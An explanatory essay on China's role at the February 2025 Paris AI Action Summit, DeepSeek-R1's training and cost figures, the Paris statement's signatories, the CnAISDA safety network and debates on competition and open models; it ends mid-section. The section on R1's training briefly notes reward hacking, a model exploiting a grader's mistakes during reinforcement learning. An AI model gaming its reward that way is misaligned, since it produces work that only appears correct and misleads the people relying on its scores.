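# China at the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 and the effect of DeepSeek-R1

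## The Paris summit and the release of DeepSeek-R1

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron and Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired it, and more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing and signed the summit's non-binding closing declaration (the Paris statement), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

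Three weeks before the summit, on 20 January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a freely downloadable model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply. The summit and the release had separate origins, and the summit already had its name and much of its emphasis eight months before R1 came out.

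### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The Paris summit was the third in a series. The British government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its main subject was the danger from the most capable models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published in 2023, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

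South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, with innovation and inclusivity as official themes alongside safety. Leaders there looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), in the text from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The UK government also reported in its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that countries had stressed innovation and inclusivity ahead of the French meeting.

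The French organisers took this further. They gave much of the programme to economic opportunity, jobs and the environmental impact of AI, and covered the dangers of advanced models mainly under one heading, "trust in AI". R1 probably added urgency in the three weeks before the summit, when several governments began to back national champions. It is unlikely to have produced the sums that dominated the news from Paris, including nearly €110 billion in private pledges for France and a €200 billion European Union initiative, since these could hardly have been assembled in three weeks.

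### What China had signed before

China took part in both earlier summits, but its government had endorsed less than its attendance might suggest. It sent Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, to Bletchley, where he said that Beijing was ready to collaborate more on an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). The Bletchley Declaration lists China among its parties, which resolved to identify shared risks and support an inclusive network of safety research but took on no binding duties. The countries at Bletchley also agreed to back a scientific survey of AI risks led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023).

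On the second day a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies met without China or any Chinese company, and agreed to collaborate on testing new models for threats to national security, safety and society. The chair's statement from that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), also announced the UK AI Safety Institute. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced models and, in some countries, tests for them.

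In Seoul the same ten countries and the European Union issued the leaders' declaration and a statement on cooperation between their safety researchers. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) lists no Chinese leader. A Chinese delegation attended the ministers' sessions the next day, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024).

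Accounts differ on whether China signed anything at the AI Seoul Summit. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) wrote that Chinese representatives signed ministerial and business statements. But the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the European Union, but not China. MLex, in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), reported on the day that China was present but not part of the agreement. The official list is the better evidence. By business statements, the Foundation may have meant commitments by Chinese companies, since China Daily (2024) reported that 16 AI companies from around the world, including from China, made safety commitments in Seoul.

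Before Paris, the Chinese government had joined the broad declaration at Bletchley but not the testing agreement or the texts that governments issued in Seoul. Its signature in Paris was therefore a return to the summit process.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, which lets it use more computation on harder questions. OpenAI's o1 was the best-known example at the end of 2024. OpenAI had published little about how it trained o1, whereas DeepSeek published its training method for R1.

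DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but its "mixture-of-experts" design uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 with reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error in which the model attempts a question, receives a score, and is adjusted towards whatever earned high scores.

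This was workable because the team chose problems whose answers a computer can check (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). A simple rule compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, and a set of test cases shows whether a program works. A second reward went to answers that kept the working in a marked-off space, apart from the final answer, but nobody graded the working itself. The team also did not use another neural network to grade these tasks, because in long training runs a model tends to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

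For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and each attempt's score counted only relative to the others:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. When all 16 attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from them. This method, called group relative policy optimization, saves a good deal of computing because it doesn't need the second network that the older standard technique uses to estimate how well each attempt is going. That network is usually about as large as the model itself.

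The first product was R1-Zero, which was trained without human-written examples of reasoning during this stage. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" at which the word "wait" suddenly became common in the model's reasoning. According to the longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that surge came after step 8,000. The engineers doubled the permitted length of an answer at about step 8,200, which may have contributed to the surge.

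R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. R1 fixed these problems, but its training relied less purely on reinforcement learning than many accounts suggest. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of which were reasoning problems and the rest tasks such as writing and translation. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

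### What DeepSeek released, and how it compared with o1

In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) called R1 "fully open-source" and put the code and models under the MIT License, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification. "Open-weight" is a more exact term, since DeepSeek did not publish R1's full training data. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Releasing the weights also limits the developer's later control over the model, and DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that further training by others could undo the model's safety protections.

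The release included six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba (Qwen) and the American company Meta (Llama) on the same 800,000 samples. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters. The licence allowed others to distil R1. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission.

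DeepSeek claimed performance "on par" with o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. Its published scores bear this out for some tasks.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
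| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 on contest mathematics and came close on competitive programming, but it was somewhat behind in science and well behind in factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China, so no single tester had run both models under the same conditions. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, provided some outside support for the comparison. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting. Newer models have long since surpassed all of these scores.

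The price difference was much larger than any gap in the table. VentureBeat reported in *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* that DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60 for o1. Using o1 therefore cost about 27 times as much. Prices do not necessarily reflect a company's costs, however, and public debate soon turned to how much DeepSeek had spent.

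### The cost figures and the market fall

The figure that became famous, about $5.6 million, is the cost of training V3. DeepSeek had published it a month before R1 appeared, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The calculation starts from hours of work by one H800, a chip made by the American company Nvidia:

- 2,664,000 hours for the main training run
- 119,000 hours to extend the length of text the model can handle
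- 5,000 hours for the final fine-tuning

Together that is 2,788,000 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it comes to $5.576 million.

DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and all trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, which are the main omission. The figure is chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, so it also excludes salaries and does not show what the company paid for its cluster of 2,048 H800s. A smaller problem is that V3 gained some of its reasoning ability by distillation from an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for fine-tuning could cover little of the cost of training that model.

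The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate of about 2.5 million hours, using general formulas that relate a model's size and data to the computing it needs. This suggests that DeepSeek trained efficiently, but within the limits those formulas predict. The saving was still large. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's total with the 30.84 million hours, on better chips, used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance. Part of that elevenfold gap comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small share of the model's parameters at a time. But the figure for one training run is a poor guide to the cost of building a company that can carry it out, and many readers in January 2025 confused the two.

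DeepSeek published no training cost for R1 itself until 17 September 2025, when the peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Nature*. The supplementary material lists 101,000 H800 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. At the same $2 an hour, those 147,000 hours cost $294,000. This sum excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model and the training of V3, the model on which R1 was built. Adding the published figure for V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million. Elizabeth Gibney, in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, noted that this is still well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost.

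The choice of chip also mattered politically, because a Chinese company had come close to the leading American AI companies using hardware that Nvidia could no longer legally sell in China. US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, had covered the H800 since 2023.

Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on Monday 27 January 2025, which took close to $600 billion off its market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to that time. CTV News reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* that investors worried cheaper systems could threaten the dominance of AI leaders such as Nvidia. DeepSeek had published the V3 figure in December and R1 a week before the fall, so explanations of why the shares dropped on that particular day are largely guesswork.

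## China's delegation, its signature and its new safety network

### Zhang Guoqing in Paris

China expressed its willingness to take part in the Paris summit long before most people had heard of DeepSeek. It did so in a joint statement on AI with France, issued when Xi Jinping visited the country in May 2024. On 4 February 2025, *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025), an AFP preview that relied largely on French officials, still listed Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang among the most prominent guests. Three days later, a notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping’s Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025), named Zhang Guoqing instead. The notice gives no reason, and Ding's attendance may only ever have been a French expectation.

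Zhang is a member of the Politburo but, unlike Ding, not of its Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body. He nevertheless travelled as Xi's special representative, a title that the vice-minister who went to Bletchley did not hold. According to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), his portfolio covers industry, information technology and work safety, and he sees AI mainly as a tool for manufacturing. That suited the summit's economic emphasis.

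In an Associated Press report published by Daily Sabah as *Trump's AI ambition, China's DeepSeek cloud AI summit in Paris* (2025), Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group took the envoy's rank as a sign that Xi wanted a bigger role in AI governance while Donald Trump pulled back. This may explain the envoy's rank, but it can't explain why China attended, because China had offered to attend six months before Trump won the election.

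DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, almost certainly did not attend, though reports conflict. Macron's office spoke of "talks" on hosting him, and the Associated Press reported the day before the summit that he had been invited but might not come. The Chinese business site TMTPost then published *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025), but the article's text mentions only the invitation. After the event, EnterpriseAM and Sky News, in a story reposted by Doonited News, reported that he did not attend. The Monday after the summit, he shook hands with Xi at a meeting in China.

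Zhang spoke on 10 February. In the official account, Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he offered to work with other countries to develop AI, keep it secure and share its benefits. He pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's position on international AI rules, which Xi announced in October 2023. He also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. The account contains no new proposal and does not mention DeepSeek or American chip restrictions.

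Zhang met Macron the same day. Xinhua reported that Macron thanked Xi for sending a representative, reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy" and wanted more dialogue with China. This is a Chinese account of Macron's words, so the emphasis may be Beijing's. An attendee who later wrote for Geopolitechs found the Chinese government delegation "quite low-key" despite its rank.

### What China signed

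The summit statement was nearly finished before Zhang arrived. Every EU member state had endorsed it as a non-binding instrument ("NBI") by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The draft that the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated the next day has almost the same wording as the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French presidency released at the end of the summit.

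The signatories set themselves six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- better coordination of international governance

Much of the Paris statement suited Beijing. When the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced Zhang's trip, he said China wanted to advance the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital policy, and to draw countries to that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The statement's signatories reaffirmed their commitment under the compact to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. They also said they looked forward to the Shanghai conference, along with meetings in Kigali, Thailand and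 Geneva. Both passages were already in the draft of 7 February, so Lin may well have been describing a text that Beijing had seen. The statement also stressed helping developing countries build AI capacity, the subject of a UN resolution that China had sponsored in 2024.

The human-rights language fits Chinese policy less well. The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based" and called for a global reflection that would include human rights law and gender equality. They also acknowledged the work of the G7 and the Council of Europe, neither of which includes China. None of this seems to have embarrassed the Chinese government. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, repeated the phrase "human rights based" in English without comment.

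The paragraph on governance changed in two ways between the draft and the final version. The drafters replaced a claim to have "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance with a weaker line in which signatories take note of discussions elsewhere. They also added a footnote linking "multistakeholder dialogues" (talks that include companies and civil society as well as governments) to the World Summit on the Information Society. That UN summit, held in 2003 and 2005, affirmed that public policy for the internet is a sovereign right of states. China usually prefers talks among governments, so the footnote would have suited it, but the documents don't show who asked for either change.

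Signing committed China to little. The statement has no deadlines, no reporting duty and no body to review compliance. Another footnote limits it to non-military uses of AI. On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to information. Ministers at Seoul had committed to defining thresholds for severe risks, in a statement that China did not sign. The Paris text has no thresholds and doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

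### How many signed, and why two did not

Press reports gave several different totals for the signatories, but the best figure is 58 countries. The French list has 58 numbered lines for countries but names only 57, because Estonia appears twice. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which makes 58. The European Union and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60, which is probably the source of the "60 countries" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Law Gazette reported 60 governments plus both unions, so it seems to have counted the unions twice. The French list also includes international bodies, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face, for a total of 73 lines. The figure of 61 in Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) matches neither list.

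The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later, a minister repeated these reasons almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The complaint about security is accurate in that the phrase "national security" does not appear in the text, but such a gap need not stop a government from signing a non-binding document. Many observers suspected that Britain was following the United States, which Downing Street denied.

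The United States gave no official reason. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* relayed reports that the Americans had objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive AI". This explanation is unconfirmed but plausible, given the administration's politics and Vance's Paris speech attacking heavy regulation.

China was one of 58 countries that signed the mildly worded statement, and its signature drew attention mostly because two of its usual critics did not sign.

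### The launch of CnAISDA

On 11 February, the day of the signing, a group of Chinese research institutions held the first public event of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. China was not among the ten members of the international network of those institutes when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) attributes this absence at least partly to the lack of a Chinese institute.

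R1 did not prompt the launch. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest study of the new body, traces the idea to a June 2024 conference in Beijing, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the prospect of a national institute. A month later the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward as candidates, and for months nobody announced a winner.

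In the end there was none. CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University, its centre of gravity, and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two think tanks linked to the industry ministry
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

The network's English and Chinese names differ. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name puts "development" first and ends with the word for "network". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, which in official usage can cover censorship as well as protection from dangerous machines.

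Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the Chinese government, chaired the launch. He told the audience that the association would represent China in dialogue with safety institutes abroad, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned that AI could eliminate humanity, credited DeepSeek with leading the way in low-cost models and then discussed the risks. Western speakers also took part, including Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued that powerful systems, like medicines, should have to meet safety standards before deployment.

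The organisers also handed out a six-point initiative. It calls on governments, institutes and companies to:

1. build a global framework with the UN as the main forum for consultation and safety institutes sharing what they learn, so that the world can curb the spread of dangerous models
2. cooperate against disinformation and against criminal or terrorist use of AI
3. agree on scientific "red lines" and set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks
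4. share information on safety standards and rules
5. set up international research networks and expert panels to identify risks
6. help developing countries with infrastructure, testing and training

The first and third points go well beyond the statement that Zhang's government signed the same day. The third is softer in the Chinese version, with a request for early warning about such systems and no mention of thresholds. The first point is also in tension with the release of open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who promoted CnAISDA in Paris, defended open models there in an exchange with Yoshua Bengio.

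### How much CnAISDA amounts to

Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time employees. Unlike the British institute and its American counterpart, CnAISDA does not test advanced models, but some of its members run their own tests. These range from checking for politically unwelcome answers to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the work is sometimes unclear. The organisers say that the association has government support, but it is unclear which part of the government provides it or what it consists of.

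The Geopolitechs attendee was sceptical of CnAISDA, seeing it as a loose network without a secretariat. The attendee thought it may have taken this form simply because Chinese safety researchers have no single leader and the government hasn't decided what it wants. Singer and colleagues are also partly sceptical. They think the party's support comes largely from wanting to take part in international discussions, and they note that the party's immediate priority is economic growth.

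Singer and colleagues are more hopeful about the people involved. Yao, Xue and others had warned about catastrophic risks for years, and CnAISDA gave them an official platform. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a hint that the group is being heard. This is weak evidence, because the leadership has many other advisers and says similar things about other technologies. CnAISDA could also be convenient for the state even if its experts are concerned about the risks. A Chinese rule requiring tests for catastrophic risks, or a body with the power to run them, would be better evidence. CnAISDA had produced neither when the study appeared.

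Since then, the network has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported. A later AI Frontiers commentary, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, still described obstacles to turning the network's ambition into influence. At the 2026 conference the network held a workshop for more than 70 people, including visitors from Britain, the United States and India, and Tsinghua's I-AIIG reported plans for more research on evaluating frontier models and more work on standards. The network has become a useful contact for foreigners who want to talk to China about AI safety, which is roughly what Xue promised in Paris. Working with it is harder for American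 partners because Washington has put one of its members, the Beijing Academy, on a trade blacklist.

### Pledges by Chinese companies

Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in time for the Paris summit. Companies had made these voluntary pledges at the Seoul summit, where Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer to sign. Signatories promise to publish a safety framework that defines what level of risk is unacceptable and what they will do when a model approaches it. The organisers did not publicise the new signatories. According to Geopolitechs, they updated the list on the summit's website two days before the opening, also adding the American companies Nvidia and Magic.

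DeepSeek was not among these signatories, but it had joined a set of domestic safety commitments, along with Alibaba, Tencent and 14 other Chinese companies, through an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. Singer and colleagues see this as China adapting foreign ideas, though they leave open whether the two sets of commitments will converge.

Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of a French-led alliance for environmentally sustainable AI, along with 35 technology companies from the United States and Europe.

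### From Paris to Shanghai and New Delhi

China made its more ambitious proposals at home. Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed suggestions on safety. China also proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that works on AI safety, found the details and timetable vague and thought it unclear how anyone would carry out the plan.

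The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led China's delegation, which returned it to the level of Bletchley. Chen presented the Global AI Governance Initiative and promised support for developing countries, according to *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026), from Tsinghua's I-AIIG. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". The summit clashed with Chinese New Year, which may explain the low attendance. Before the summit, India's consul general in Shanghai had written on WeChat that China's decision to come was a sign of better relations between the two countries, according to NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit, signalling thaw in tech diplomacy*.

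China endorsed the closing declaration in New Delhi, and this time the United States did too, so China's signature no longer stood out. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations supported the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments.

In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed in 2025, with 29 founding members. The launch took place at that year's conference in Shanghai, where Xi himself gave the keynote. The organisation is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, a departure for China, which had long preferred to handle AI through the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding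 nations* (2026) names eight of the members. Of these, Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan had signed the Paris statement, while Russia, Pakistan, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon had not.

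## How DeepSeek changed the debate on competition and open models

DeepSeek's founder did not go to Paris, but other people mentioned his company constantly in speeches and interviews. They credited R1 with turning governments from AI safety towards a race between countries, giving Europe hope of catching up, and strengthening the case for open models. R1 had been out for only three weeks, though, and most of these developments had begun earlier. Its influence is much easier to see in the arguments people used in Paris than in the summit's agenda, the investment pledges or the wording of the Paris statement.

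### From safety to a race between countries

Some observers thought R1 had come to dominate the summit before it began. New America's *DeepSeek’s Disruption* (2025), published four days before the opening, described policymakers arriving to an "upended" agenda. In the BBC's *World leaders set to vie for AI domination at Paris summit*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said DeepSeek had made everybody realise that China was "a force to be reckoned with".

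Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in CNBC's *‘Game on’: Tech execs say DeepSeek ramps up China-U.S. competition* that only two countries could build AI at scale, and he compared this to a world in which only two countries could build electricity. In his view, R1 confirmed a contest between democratic AI led by the United States and authoritarian AI led by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this view. In late January, Lehane had argued in *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition* that America would hand the future to the party unless it built AI infrastructure faster, and he proposed Stargate, OpenAI's own data-centre venture, as the remedy.

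Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called R1 probably the best work he had seen from China and said it "changes things on a geopolitical scale", but he saw no new scientific advance in it, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami. In *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, Sun and Mackenzie (2025) reported that he also found DeepSeek's cost figure of under $6 million "a little bit misleading". Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told CNBC that R1 would not disturb the geopolitical balance "at this stage".

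The French had turned the summit away from safety months before R1's release, and more than 700 participants had joined their working groups, according to the Élysée's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. R1 therefore can't explain the shift. The organisers' views contributed to it. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

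The race between countries was also well under way in Washington before R1 came out. In the week before the release, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to American AI chips, and an order to speed up the building of AI data centres on federal land. Donald Trump announced the Stargate venture on 21 January, one day after R1's release and six days before the market fall. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to spend at least $100 billion on it, and perhaps $500 billion over four years, so it must have been in preparation before R1 was released.

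In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, attributed the change to French ambition, the open-source movement and DeepSeek, which he thought had intensified the focus on geopolitical competition. This seems about right, except that he leaves out Stargate. R1 and Stargate appeared within a day of each other, so it is hard to say how much of the talk in Paris was due to either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, headed its summary "Safety Is Out and Competition Is In", but it put the United States and France first among the competitors.

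Many people in the West had assumed that export controls were keeping China well behind in AI, and R1 made that assumption hard to maintain. The idea of an AI race was already popular, but R1 made China a more convincing rival to the United States.

### Europe's "third way"

On the eve of the summit, Macron argued that countries caught between the United States and China, such as France and India, could find a "third way" to become AI powers. Clara Chappaz, his minister for AI, told the French start-up news site Maddyness that by the same phrase she meant AI that puts ethics, sustainability and inclusion first and isn't controlled by a few companies. The goal of both versions is AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build or run AI without depending on foreign suppliers.

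R1 gave some Europeans hope of catching up without spending on the American scale, according to *AI summit in Paris* by the German technology site heise online. Jamal Atif, an AI professor at Paris-Dauphine University, said in a report by the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV that DeepSeek had "shown us how you can do it" and that Europe had the talent to do the same. Macron drew the same lesson. "Everybody thought you always had to be bigger and stronger," he said, before praising DeepSeek for adapting OpenAI's accessible innovations more frugally.

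The ambition was much older than R1. France has had a national AI strategy since 2018 and had spent about €2.5 billion on it by the summit. At the European level, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, points to a €3 billion package for AI start-ups and small companies, the European Chips Act, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which recommended more investment.

R1 was also a less encouraging example for European companies than it first appeared, because DeepSeek had trained it on top of V3, a very large model that few of them could have matched. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman told CNBC in Paris that "large models still really matter". A European team could copy DeepSeek's published method, but it would still need a strong base model, whether its own or another developer's.

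### The French and European pledges

Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it for data centres. Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* lists the main pledges:

- €30–50 billion for a data centre of about one gigawatt, with backing from the United Arab Emirates and its investment fund MGX
- €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield, including up to €15 billion for data centres
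- €3 billion from the French telecoms group Iliad

The Emirati and Canadian money comes to €50–70 billion, roughly half to two-thirds of the total. This is better evidence of France's appeal to foreign investors than of its independence from them. MGX also backed Stargate.

The European Union's plan, InvestAI, was larger. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she aimed to mobilise €200 billion, with €50 billion from the EU and the rest from companies and investors (Fortune, 2025). More than 60 European companies had announced their pledges the day before. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for developing the most complex models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Von der Leyen rejected the view that Europe was too late, saying the race was "far from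 being over" in a speech excerpted by Reuters.

The French investments do not look like a response to R1. Macron compared their total with "big recent announcements made in the US", evidently meaning Stargate, and called it "at the right scale". France had been seeking data-centre investors for some time. Microsoft had promised €4 billion at a French investment summit in 2024, and the government promoted the country's plentiful nuclear power to investors. France's net electricity exports that year were 89 terawatt-hours. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* notes that attracting investment was also one of France's goals for the AI summit.

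### Why more spending followed a cheap model

Cheaper AI can increase total spending, which is one explanation for Europe's plans to spend hundreds of billions even if DeepSeek had shown that good AI could be cheap. For example, if the cost of an answer falls by 90% and people ask for more than ten times as many answers, total spending rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Within days of the market fall, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a similar argument about R1's long-run effect, but he thought investors had reason to wonder whether companies were building too much in the short run.

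A company that needs only a tenth of the computing for the same result can also keep its old budget and train a far more ambitious model. The big American companies Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft behaved much like this. They planned to raise their combined capital spending by more than 45% in 2025, and R1 did not make them cut back. Whittaker told CNBC that efficiency gains had not historically weakened the industry's belief that bigger is better.

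A country that wants AI sovereignty needs computing power on its own territory, whoever makes the models. Open-weight models arguably make local data centres more valuable, because their operators can run a strong model without asking its developer. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), published on the summit's first day, put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 4%. It proposed that France aim for 5–6 gigawatts by 2028, at a cost of €200–250 billion, about twice what Macron had just announced.

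The premise that R1 was cheap was also doubtful. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, which is far more than $6 million, though still far below the budgets of the leading American AI companies.

Pajot (2025), in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, a memo for the French think tank Ifri, shared some of these doubts and called R1 more an optimisation of existing technology than a revolution. But Pajot thought it gave Europe a reason to question a strategy based only on computing power and to bet on open innovation. European leaders talked about open innovation but raised money for computing power. Europe still depended on the United States in June 2026, when Washington tightened foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* described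 Europeans as still worried about how few credible European alternatives there were.

### The clause on open models

The Paris statement explicitly mentions open models once. The signatories say their actions rest on three principles: science, solutions and policy standards. They qualify "solutions" with the phrase "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks".

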